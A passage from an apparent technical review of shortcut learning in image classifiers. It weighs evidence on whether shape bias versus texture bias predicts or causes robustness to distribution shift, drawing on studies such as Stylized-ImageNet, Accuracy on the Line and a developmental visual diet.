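The networks' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's ImageNet score was a poor predictor of its rank on the pixelated images. On ObjectNet the networks had similar accuracy, but any two gave different answers to about half the images, compared with a quarter for ImageNet photographs of the same categories. Larger networks trained on far more data were more accurate, but their accuracy also varied more on altered images than on ordinary ones.

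The problem also affected medical models. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. Copies of a skin-disease classifier varied in accuracy on one skin type by more than chance would easily explain, though D'Amour and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

### What a good test score can establish

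These experiments support an argument that a good test score does not show that a model learned the intended cue. The argument has four premises, each open to objection.

*Two cues identify the label on nearly all the training data.* Large, varied datasets contain exceptions, and a few can be enough to teach a model the intended cue. In a game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, agents learned to run right and often ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In other cases, small changes to the training data don't work so well. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, the agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear over quite a large area during training. Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting more data does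 not alone remove systematic biases.

*The designer intends one of those cues and not the other.* This premise holds only in a weaker form, because a designer can welcome both cues and still want shape to decide when they conflict. Texture is often a legitimate feature, and a designer may be glad that a model uses fur to recognize a cat. Geirhos and colleagues grant that texture is important and object only to a model that treats it as the whole definition. This is a good reason not to call every use of texture a shortcut.

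The test data pair the cues in the same way as the training data, so a model scores about the same whichever cue it uses. Developers can get evidence of which cue the model learned by testing on data that break the pairing, as the maze researchers did. An ordinary test score can even favor a model that uses the unintended cue. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information missing from the rest of the image, in which case the model with the best test score would have to use them.

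Nothing else about training ensures that the model learns the intended cue. Even a helpful bias in the network can be unreliable. Brown and Young's agents leaned toward shape, but that lean reversed for red diamonds, and in the simpler maze a new seed was enough to change an agent's preference.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that results from toy mazes may not carry over to larger systems, where objects rarely have pure colors and the training data are far more varied. The ImageNet experiment shows that seeds also matter for ordinary photographs, but it measured accuracy, not cue preference. Accuracy differed by a few percentage points between seeds, whereas the maze agents differed in which object they pursued. The premise that a model is not guaranteed to learn the intended cue is therefore well supported, but neither experiment measures how often a large model trained on varied data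 learns the wrong one.

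## Does a model's shape bias predict its accuracy on shifted data?

A developer who knows which cue a model follows may hope to predict how the model will do on new data. Such a prediction can take three forms:

- Ranking compares several models on one shift. If shape bias predicts in this sense, the model with the higher score will usually be the more accurate one on, say, blurred photographs.
- Intervention changes the cue that a model uses and predicts that its errors will change as a result.
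- Forecasting takes a particular setting, such as one grocer's stock of fruit, and predicts how many errors a model will make there before anyone runs it.

Shape bias might predict how models rank on shifted data without predicting their error rates or how raising a model's shape bias would affect its accuracy. For example, old networks might have both a low shape bias and low accuracy on blurred photographs merely because they are old. Shape bias would then rank models well, but raising it in an old network might not change that network's accuracy. Comparisons of existing models mostly test ranking.

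### One architecture, 48 ways of training

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) is the most careful test. It compares 48 ResNet-50 networks, none of them trained on data from outside ImageNet. Fifteen were trained against adversarial attacks of different strengths, including zero. Another 12 were trained with various methods of altering the images, 10 used modern training recipes, and six first learned, without labels, to match altered copies of the same image. Three were trained on stylized images. The last two were the original ResNet-50 and one whose random filters stayed fixed during training.

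Gavrikov and Keuper measured shape bias on the standard cue-conflict images and averaged each network's accuracy over four groups of tests:

- Ordinary images came from ImageNet's validation set, the same set with corrected labels, and ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected by the original method.
- The robustness group combined 19 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, ten further kinds, and ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.
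- The concept group contained cartoons, toys and other renditions of objects, hand-drawn sketches, and stylized photographs.
- For the adversarial group, an algorithm made tiny changes to each image, calculated to make that particular network fail.

They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which without ties is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a network's rank on shape bias and its rank on accuracy, and $n$ is the number of networks. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

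| Accuracy on | All 48 networks | Adversarially trained | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | −0.76 | −0.98 | −0.60 |
| Robustness group | −0.53 | −0.91 | Not significant |
| Concept group | Not significant | Not significant | 0.41 |
| Adversarial attacks | 0.47 | Not significant | Not significant |

Networks with a higher shape bias were generally less accurate on both ordinary and corrupted images. Across all the networks, shape bias correlated positively only with accuracy under adversarial attack, and that correlation disappeared within each subgroup. The networks trained against such attacks had most of the high shape-bias scores, which is enough to produce a correlation when all the networks are combined.

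The adversarially trained networks differ almost only in the attack used during training. As the attack gets stronger, shape bias rises from 21% to about 70% and ordinary accuracy falls from 76% to about 55%. The correlation of −0.98 therefore mostly reflects the effect of attack strength on both measures. Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that this group of networks is unusually uniform.

A strong relationship can also give a non-significant rank correlation, because the test detects only steady rises or falls. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack rises from 19% to 66% as shape bias goes from 21% to 45%, then drops to 53% at a shape bias of 72%. Accuracy on the concept group follows a similar curve, and both peak in networks that classify by shape and by texture about equally often.

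Individual networks show how little the score settles. Three with almost the same shape bias performed very differently:

| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary ImageNet images | Corrupted (ImageNet-C) | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two combined augmentation methods | 52% | 76% | 60% | 40% |
| Added noise | 51% | 67% | 44% | 48% |
| Adversarial, moderate strength | 54% | 69% | 37% | 65% |

The ability to recognize images from fine detail alone was a better predictor, though few people would think it desirable. Gavrikov and Keuper removed the coarse structure from photographs, leaving fine detail that often resembles noise, and measured how much accuracy each network kept. This score correlated at 0.65 with ordinary accuracy, 0.79 with the robustness group and 0.53 with the concept group, but at −0.40 with accuracy under attack. Even the highest-scoring network recognized only about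 9% of these images, and the gains leveled off once a network could use a little fine detail. The positive correlations are still some evidence against the idea that networks become more reliable as they become more like people.

### How mixing architectures can reverse the sign

Studies that pool different architectures usually find the opposite. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, found a correlation of +0.45 between shape bias and ordinary accuracy across 624 ImageNet models. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that higher shape bias went with higher accuracy, more resistance to attack and better performance on unfamiliar image styles across 326 models.

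Both signs can be correct, as four invented models show:

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, first version | 20% | 74% |
| CNN, second version | 30% | 70% |
| Transformer, first version | 40% | 84% |
| Transformer, second version | 50% | 80% |

Within each architecture, the version with more shape bias is less accurate. Across all four models, shape bias and accuracy have a correlation of +0.66, because the transformers are higher on both. Kim's group saw the same reversal in real networks tested on the conflict images.

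Training data can have the same effect as architecture. Hesse and colleagues compared 24 vision-language models with networks of the same design trained on labels. The average shape bias was 56% for the vision-language models and 35% for the others. On unfamiliar styles, the vision-language models kept nearly all their ordinary accuracy, while the others kept 56%. But vision-language models also train on far more images, including drawings and paintings, so a set of models that includes them would show a positive correlation between shape bias and accuracy on shifted data even if shape bias had no effect. Hesse's group found that data size didn't account for the whole advantage. Four of their five style tests use sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes or stylized photographs, which remove or replace the usual texture. A model that can use shape should do well on these almost by definition.

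Pooling different architectures probably doesn't explain the whole correlation. In Oliveira's data, shape bias and accuracy correlated at 0.78 within the ResNeXt family of CNNs, but the correlation within the main family of vision transformers was not significant. Even the 0.78 may partly reflect differences in size and training among the ResNeXt networks. A correlation that comes from architecture can still help someone choose from a similar mix of models, but not when all the candidates share an architecture.

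### Shifts that damage shape

Shape bias can't rank models correctly on every shift if some shifts damage shape more than texture. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) looked for such shifts using ResNet-50s and a balanced subset of ImageNet with 64 categories of animals and 64 of manufactured objects. They first trained networks on one cue at a time. For shape, they used edge drawings and maps that keep the least repetitive parts of an image. For texture, they cut photographs into grids and shuffled the pieces.

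| Accuracy | Shape, intact images | Texture, intact images | Shape, corrupted images | Texture, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 69% | 74% | 25% | 28% |
| Manufactured objects | 71% | 62% | 34% | 19% |

Texture was the better cue for animals and shape for manufactured objects, whether or not the images were corrupted. The preferences of a network trained on unaltered photographs of all 128 categories differed in the same direction. When texture and shape conflicted, the network followed texture 79% of the time for animals and 60% for manufactured objects, so its average score describes neither group well.

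The researchers then trained two networks on all the categories, replacing about half the photographs with shape versions for one network and with texture versions for the other. They tested both on 15 kinds of corruption.

| Corruption | Shape-trained network | Texture-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 23.4% |
| Snow | 39.5% | 28.3% |
| Defocus blur | 42.4% | 42.7% |
| Zoom blur | 44.2% | 50.8% |
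| Elastic distortion | 56.6% | 60.5% |
| Average of all 15 | 45.6% | 41.3% |

The shape-trained network scored higher on average and on ten of the corruptions. The texture-trained one scored higher on elastic distortion and all four kinds of blur, although its lead on defocus blur was tiny. Qiu's group found a larger gap on defocus blur when they compared two versions of AugMix, a method that randomly alters training images. The network trained with only color changes, which leave shape intact, scored 46.4%, while the one trained with only shifts, shears and rotations scored 57.1%. Standard AugMix, which uses both kinds of change, had the best average of the three versions.

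Qiu and colleagues explain the blur results by arguing that blur changes shape more than texture. This is surprising because Jiang's group used Gaussian blur to weaken texture. The conflict may come from what "shape" meant in training. A network trained on thin, sharp edge drawings has learned a form of shape that blur destroys, but a blurred cat still has a broad outline for a network that can use it. Having seen similar images in training may also help. The AugMix version trained with color changes had seen images with altered contrast, and it won on that test by 68.9% to 45.1%. Qiu's group also notes that blurred and distorted images are closer to the texture-trained network's training data.

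*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that as shape bias rose, accuracy on changes of style usually rose too, but accuracy on a group of noise tests fell. In Qiu's experiment, by contrast, the shape-trained network was more accurate on noise. The studies used different kinds of training to raise shape bias, which may explain the disagreement. Ranking networks by shape bias would correctly predict their relative accuracy on noise in only one of the two studies.

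### Coping with the loss of either cue

A network that can use both shape and texture should be able to rely on one when a shift damages the other. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) based a score on this idea in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* and tested it on 43 image classifiers, including CNNs, transformers, CNN-transformer hybrids and vision-language models.

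They made two versions of each photograph. For the shape version, they used edge-enhancing diffusion, which repeatedly spreads color along edges but very little across them, so fur blurs into a smooth area while the cat's outline stays sharp. For the texture version, they scattered 32 points over the image, assigned every pixel to its nearest point, and filled each of the resulting cells with a random piece of the same photograph. Their robustness score is

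$$R = \frac{Q_S + Q_T}{2\,Q_O}$$

where $Q_S$, $Q_T$ and $Q_O$ are accuracy on the shape version, the texture version and the original. A ResNet-101 scored 32.6%, 84.8% and 98.9%, so its $R$ is 0.59. The best model, a large transformer called EVA02, reached 0.96.

Heinert and colleagues then changed contrast, removed coarse or fine detail, and added two kinds of noise. They averaged the share of accuracy each model kept.

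| Score | Rank correlation with robustness to corruption |
|---|---|
| $R$, from both versions | 0.951 |
| Accuracy on the shape version alone | 0.887 |
| Shape bias on conflict images | 0.793 |
| Shape bias calculated from the two versions | 0.707 |

The two shape-bias scores were the worst predictors. For example, the models ConvFormer and DPN92 have almost the same shape bias on conflict images (28% and 26%), but $R$ is 0.72 for ConvFormer and 0.59 for DPN92. ConvFormer kept 68% of its accuracy under corruption, and DPN92 kept 59%.

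$R$ averages two retained accuracies, so a network scores high by coping without either cue rather than by preferring one. It also tests robustness itself, because smoothing an image and breaking it up both damage the image, and models that withstand this damage will probably withstand blur and noise. Heinert's group chose its way of extracting texture after comparing several on these classifiers, so 0.951 may be slightly too high. The choice strongly affects the shape-bias version, whose correlation with robustness ranged from −0.52 to 0.56 with other ways of extracting texture.

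The order was different for 23 models that label every pixel of a street scene or other view. Shape bias calculated from the two versions predicted their robustness better than $R$ did. On street scenes, the best correlation was 0.81 for shape bias and 0.57 for $R$. Performance on the original images, which uses no information about cues, correlated with robustness at 0.50 on street scenes and 0.72 on the other dataset.

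### Accuracy on the line

The main alternative to shape bias as a predictor of accuracy on shifted data is accuracy on ordinary test data, which developers usually already know. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to transformers, and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. On many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. For satellite images from later years, scored on the world region with the lowest accuracy, it accounted for 98.4%.

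The line is straight only on a transformed scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0$, a model with 84.1% accuracy on ordinary images will have about 76% accuracy on shifted ones, and a model with 97.7% will fall to about 92%. Both lose accuracy, but the second remains more accurate. Changing a model's size, training length or amount of training data almost always moved it along the line rather than off it.

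Miller's group derived such a line for a simple case. Two classes form round clouds of points centered at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The shift multiplies the distance between the centers by $\alpha$ and the width of the clouds by $\gamma$, and also moves the centers in a random direction. In very high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction a classifier uses, so this movement hardly affects accuracy, and the slope is $\alpha/\gamma$ for every linear classifier. The argument fails if the shift moves the centers along a direction the classifiers have learned to use. Pairing a cue that many classifiers rely on with a different label than usual would be such a shift, so the derivation gives little reason to expect a line in that case.

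The linear relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy already had known exceptions in 2021. On Camelyon17, a set of tumor slides from several hospitals, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. When Miller and colleagues added noise to small photographs, the linear relation accounted for only 44% of the variation if the noise was plain random noise, but 93% if it had the same statistical pattern as the photographs.

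### Where the line breaks

Many researchers took the linear correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy as a sign that shortcuts rarely matter in practice, since a model that gained ordinary accuracy from a shortcut should lose accuracy when the shortcut fails. Later work disputes this interpretation more than the correlation itself. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can make the correlation negative. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on an unstable cue, and proved that the correlation disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still showed the correlation, so these benchmarks are poor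 tests of whether a model's reliance on a cue matters.

A positive correlation over a whole test set can also hide a negative one in part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an optimization procedure to search shifted test sets for images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. The table gives the largest such group in each set, counting only groups with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

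| Shifted test set | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 75% |
| Tumor slides from another hospital | 25% or 40%, depending on the hospital |
| Everyday objects from another collection | 30% |
| Wildlife photographs from another camera | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons | 6% |

Over all the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86, but within a group of 55,000 images it was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. A search for negative correlations might find them by luck, so the researchers checked the groups on models not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive in random groups of images and was almost zero in the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlation.

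Of these, the sketches come closest to testing color and texture, since a sketch removes most of both. They also have the smallest group of exceptions, perhaps because the paintings and cartoons in the training data had already made surface detail less reliable. The search needs correct labels for the shifted images, so it can find a hidden failure afterwards but can't predict one.

### What a cue score adds to accuracy

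A cue score is useful for ranking only if it improves on ordinary accuracy. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes this kind of correction for language models, removing the effect of ordinary performance before comparing results on different shifts. For a cue score $c$, shifted accuracy $s$ and ordinary accuracy $a$, the corrected figure is the partial correlation

$$r_{cs \cdot a} = \frac{r_{cs} - r_{ca}\,r_{sa}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ca}^2)(1-r_{sa}^2)}}$$

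In Gavrikov and Keuper's networks, shape bias correlates at −0.53 with accuracy on the robustness group and −0.76 with ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy correlates at 0.78 and 0.85 with accuracy on the two collections of corrupted images. If its correlation with the whole group is about 0.8, the partial correlation between shape bias and robustness, controlling for ordinary accuracy, is about +0.2, which is not significant with 48 networks. Controlling for ordinary accuracy therefore removes the apparent harm from shape bias but does not reveal a clear benefit.

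Heinert's published figures for 15 ImageNet-trained classifiers show the same pattern. Robustness to corruption has a rank correlation of about 0.86 with ordinary accuracy, 0.80 with shape bias on conflict images and 0.94 with $R$. With ordinary accuracy held constant, the correlation falls to about 0.24 for shape bias and 0.74 for $R$. These values are rough because there are only 15 models and their ordinary accuracies all lie between 98.3% and 99.7%. Ordinary accuracy would also predict robustness less well if the comparison included vision-language models, which are less accurate on ordinary images but fairly robust.

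Shape bias adds information beyond ordinary accuracy when the shift disrupts texture. In Gavrikov and Keuper's study, ordinary accuracy had no significant correlation with accuracy on stylized photographs. Shape bias had a correlation of about 0.57 with accuracy on those photographs among the 45 networks that had not trained on the stylized dataset. This finding is close to circular because style transfer also produced the images used to measure shape bias, but shape bias is still a better predictor than ordinary accuracy on this shift.

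Knowing which cues a model relies on is needed in practice. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data, and found that they fail when groups within the data differ in a cue strongly tied to the label. Ordinary groups, such as single object categories, did not cause the same failure.

Measures of how a model reaches its answer can sometimes predict accuracy under shift much better than ordinary accuracy does alone. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a measure of how well a model's reasoning steps match the video it is describing correlated at 0.83 with the accuracy the model kept under shift, and at 0.68 after correction for ordinary accuracy. However, the 24 data points come from only eight models on three benchmarks, and the measure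 does not involve texture or shape.

### A poor measure or an irrelevant cue?

These studies tested the shape-bias score, so their results may not apply to the use of shape itself. There is good evidence that the two differ. In tests by Kim's group and by Doshi and colleagues, adversarial training raised shape bias without making networks much better at using shape.

Random errors in a measurement also shrink correlations. If a score has reliability $\rho$, the share of its variation that is real, then

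$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho}$$

With a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.45 would appear as 0.32. Among Gavrikov and Keuper's 33 networks without adversarial training, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so 0.32 would count as a null result. The networks' shape bias also covers a narrow range. It is 35% or less in 29 of the 33, and none comes near the human level of 96%, so the study can't show how a ResNet-50 that used shape as people do would perform.

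Random error can't turn a positive correlation into one of −0.60, though. That would take a systematic fault, and the shape-bias ratio has one, because it rises when a network gets worse at recognizing texture. Networks that can no longer use texture would then have high shape-bias scores and low accuracy, as adversarially trained networks do.

Even a better measure, such as sensitivity to shape, may predict accuracy on shifted data only because it identifies the better networks, which ordinary accuracy already does. In Kim's tests, sensitivity to shape rose with ordinary accuracy. The faults in the shape-bias score are a good reason not to conclude that cues are irrelevant. But the same faults affect any ranking based on the score, so pointing them out doesn't help a developer who has to choose between two models using only their shape-bias scores.

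## Does making a model more shape-biased make it more robust?

Changing a model's shape bias can be a better test of whether the bias affects robustness than comparing finished models, which can't settle the question. If a network fails on noisy photographs because it relies on texture, making it rely less on texture should reduce those failures, provided nothing else changes. Researchers still build on this idea. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), for example, describes an effort to make networks more robust to corrupted images by raising their shape bias.

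The proviso is hard to meet. Researchers usually change a network's cue by retraining it on altered images, and new images can teach a network other things as well. As a rough model, the change in accuracy on shifted images is

$$\Delta A = b\,\Delta s + e$$

where $\Delta s$ is the change in shape bias, $b$ is the accuracy gained per point of shape bias, and $e$ is the effect of everything else that the new training changed. An experiment that measures only $\Delta A$ and $\Delta s$ can't separate $b$ from $e$. A network may become both more shape-biased and more robust even if $b$ is zero.

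### Painting over the texture

The best-known attempt to change the bias is in the paper where Geirhos and colleagues introduced the cue-conflict test. Its title ends "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". The researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet.

They used a style-transfer algorithm called AdaIN, which is much faster than the one behind the cue-conflict images. The training and test images therefore came from different algorithms, so the network couldn't do well merely by getting used to one of them. AdaIN runs the photograph and the painting through a trained network. For each filter, it adjusts the photograph's responses $x$ to have the same mean and spread as the painting's:

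$$x' = \sigma_{\text{painting}}\,\frac{x - \mu_{\text{photo}}}{\sigma_{\text{photo}}} + \mu_{\text{painting}}$$

Another network turns the adjusted responses back into a picture. A photograph of a lemur might become a lemur-shaped figure in thick brushstrokes. The brushstrokes carry no information about the label, because the painting was chosen at random.

Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNet-9, which can use only very small image patches, to check that stylized images contained little useful texture. Its top five predictions included the correct label for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of stylized images when it was trained on those. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell much less, from 93% to 79%.

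Training on stylized images alone raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Another network was trained on both stylized and ordinary images, and a copy of it was then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized images only | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
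| Both together | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary photographs | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The detection score measures how well a system built on the network locates objects in another photo collection, and higher is better. Corruption error is the network's error on ImageNet-C as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better. ImageNet-C tests networks on images with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage.

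The network with the 81% shape bias did not improve on either test. The networks trained on both kinds of image did improve, but Geirhos and colleagues did not report shape bias for those networks, so the results don't show that the gains grew with shape bias.

Corruption error understates the robustness of the network trained only on stylized images, though. That network was 16 points less accurate than the ordinary one on clean photographs but almost as accurate on corrupted images, so corruption reduced its accuracy less. It also beat the ordinary network on nearly all of a separate set of distortions, including noise and low contrast, and approached human accuracy.

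Blur was the exception in that set, and the stylized network also had higher error than the ordinary network on three of the four kinds of blur in ImageNet-C. On defocus blur, its error was 88.8, compared with 74.7 for the ordinary network. This fits poorly with the idea that relying on texture causes the failures, because blur removes fine texture, which a network that no longer depends on texture shouldn't need. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges, which would mean that stylized training replaced one fragile cue with another.

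The networks with mixed training started from the weights of a network already trained on ImageNet, then trained for another 45 epochs on a dataset twice the size. The standard network they were compared with didn't have this extra training, so some of the gain might have come from longer training, regardless of the images used.

Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs removed about 60% of the improvement in corruption error but raised the detection score to its highest value. If fine-tuning brought back the reliance on texture, as it did with Park's artificial textures, that could explain the first change but not both.

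### Edges without paint

If shape bias caused the robustness, raising shape bias in another way should also make networks more robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* using edge maps, which show an object's contours as white lines on black and leave out its surface. They used 20 ImageNet categories and the ResNet-18 architecture, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50. They trained most networks first on one kind of altered image, then on a mixture of altered images and ordinary photographs.

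They also varied style inside the network as it processed ordinary photographs. They replaced the painting's mean and spread in the AdaIN formula with random numbers, which made style a poor guide to the label. With this addition, the edge-trained network gave the shape answer for 193 of 400 conflict images, up from 155.

The table shows each network's answers to 100 conflict images and its average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The values in the shape-bias column are calculated from the published counts using the standard formula.

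| Altered images in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

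All six networks classified about 87% of clean photographs correctly, so differences in ordinary accuracy can't explain the last column.

Training on edge maps made the network much more shape-biased but slightly less accurate on corrupted images. If shape bias alone explained the changes in accuracy, each added point of shape bias would have lowered accuracy by 0.05 points in the edge-trained network and raised it by 0.18 points in the network trained on stylized photographs. Shape bias can't have both effects in the same tests, so the two kinds of training must also differ in some other way that affects accuracy.

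Mummadi and colleagues ranked the networks by their number of shape answers, which puts the network trained on edge maps ahead of the one trained on stylized photographs. The standard ratio reverses that order, because stylized training nearly eliminated texture answers. The edge-trained network's greater use of texture might explain why it was less robust than the stylized-trained one, but not why it did worse than the ordinary network, which had a far lower shape bias by either measure. It also doesn't explain why training on blended images produced the best accuracy on corrupted images and the lowest shape bias of the five altered kinds of training.

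The blend is the main evidence for Mummadi's alternative account. Each training image was an average of a photograph and a stylized edge map, so the natural texture remained visible under the added style. In this account, stylization helps because it is a strong form of data augmentation that shows a network the same objects in many different appearances, all still fairly close to natural photographs. The network learns features that persist across changes in appearance, whether or not they involve shape, and a higher shape bias is a by-product.

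An experiment with another CNN, DenseNet-121, separates the effect of style variety from the effect of edges. Blending photographs with plain edge maps raised accuracy on corrupted images from 62.7% to only 65.0%, while blending them with stylized edge maps raised it to 79.0%. Taking the styles from other photographs in the training set worked almost as well as taking them from paintings. The original photograph matters too, since robustness fell when either it or the stylized edges dominated the blend.

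The main pattern held for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and the compact CNN MobileNetV2. It also held in a partial repeat with 200 categories, where adding edge maps to the stylized training data raised the number of shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880 but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 52.4% to 47.7%.

These results refute the claim that raising shape bias is enough to make a network robust. Gavrikov and Keuper cite them as a counterexample, and their own comparison of 48 networks also found no general link between shape bias and robustness. But the results leave open whether better use of shape has some benefit. Training on thin, sharp lines may have helped the network use shape while also making it depend on details that noise and blur destroy. In that case, $b$ in the formula would be positive and $e$ negative. Gavrikov and Keuper also caution that a bias that is not enough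 by itself might still help in combination with other changes.

Mummadi and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary network needs new features. They froze its filters and retrained only the scale and shift settings of its normalization layers, which control how strongly each feature counts. Retraining these settings on blurred images raised accuracy on blur from 43% to 77%, and retraining them on stylized images raised shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The blur result doesn't measure robustness to new corruptions, because the network was retrained on the same type of corruption it was tested on. But the results show that the network already had features useful for shape and for blurred images, with little weight on them. Changing which cue a network relies on may therefore partly mean reweighting features it already has.

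### Training on an infant's view

The developmental visual diet of Lu and colleagues is stronger evidence for a link between shape and robustness. The training images become clearer as a simulated child grows up. Each training epoch corresponds to a certain number of months of life, and the researchers fitted the schedule to published measurements of children's and adults' eyesight.

To imitate poor acuity, they blurred the images. The width of the blur is

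$$\sigma = \frac{4 \cdot (20/600) \cdot w}{100\,v}$$

where $w$ is the width of the image in pixels and $v$ is acuity as a fraction, such as 20/600 for a newborn. An image 224 pixels wide gets a blur of about 9 pixels at birth and 0.3 pixels at normal adult acuity. To imitate immature color vision, they mixed the color image with a gray copy, starting from pure gray and moving to full color.

For contrast sensitivity, they split each image into its spatial frequencies, from broad gradations to fine detail, and deleted every component weaker than

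$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,k\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest component, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at $t$ months on a scale from 0 to 1, $k$ sets the threshold at birth, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly that threshold falls. Lu and colleagues argue that strong components carry most of an object's overall structure and that weak ones resemble texture. If they are right, this step removes texture fairly directly.

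They tried combinations of settings on 280,000 images, chose three versions, and used them on ImageNet and on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. On ecoset, the version tuned for shape reached the 90% shape bias mentioned earlier. A balanced version reached 83% and was 4.3 points less accurate than the baseline on ordinary images. Shape bias also rose substantially in eight other architectures, including two vision transformers.

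Lu and colleagues tested the networks on images corrupted in 16 ways, at five strengths. At high strengths, the balanced network was about twice as accurate as the baseline on noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on pixelation, compression and similar corruptions. As blur increased, its accuracy stayed fairly close to people's. Under one strong adversarial attack that used the network's gradients, it was 39% accurate, compared with 11% for the baseline.

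Unlike stylized training, this method improved performance on blur, probably because the network trained on many blurred images. The baseline's training also included some random blur, but much less. Noise is a fairer test because neither network trained on it. But a network trained on images with their weak components removed may learn to ignore weak detail in general, including noise. That would improve robustness whether or not the network made better use of an object's outline.

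Two results suggest that robustness rose with shape bias. In most tests, robustness increased from the version with the lowest shape bias to the one with the highest. When Lu and colleagues varied acuity, contrast and color separately, varying contrast raised shape bias the most and also gave the largest gains in robustness to most kinds of image damage. Varying acuity or color alone helped with some kinds of blur and with compression, but hardly at all with noise or weather. Varying all three together gave the broadest improvement.

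Longer training on degraded images could explain the same ordering. The three versions reach the simulated age of 25 after about 75, 150 and 300 of the 300 epochs, so the most shape-biased network also trained on degraded images the longest. The contrast step might also affect shape bias and robustness independently. The separate trials used only one network per condition, so small differences between them are unreliable.

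A control experiment by Lu and colleagues nearly separated the two explanations for robustness, the variety of the training images and the use of shape. They gave a network the same levels of acuity, contrast and color in random order, which kept the variety the same. Averaged over three networks, shape bias was lower than with the developmental order. Equal robustness in the randomly ordered network would favor variety as the explanation, and lower robustness would make the use of shape more plausible, but the published comparison covers only shape bias.

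The diet seems to improve the use of overall shape. In the test with scenes that form a large, simple shape, the version tuned for shape named the shape in 36% of images, compared with 9% for a standard ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on stylized images. Stylized training raised shape bias to 81% but improved this ability only a little, so a high shape-bias score doesn't guarantee that a network uses overall shape well. If using overall shape makes networks robust, the diet tests the hypothesis better than stylized training does.

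### A change without new images

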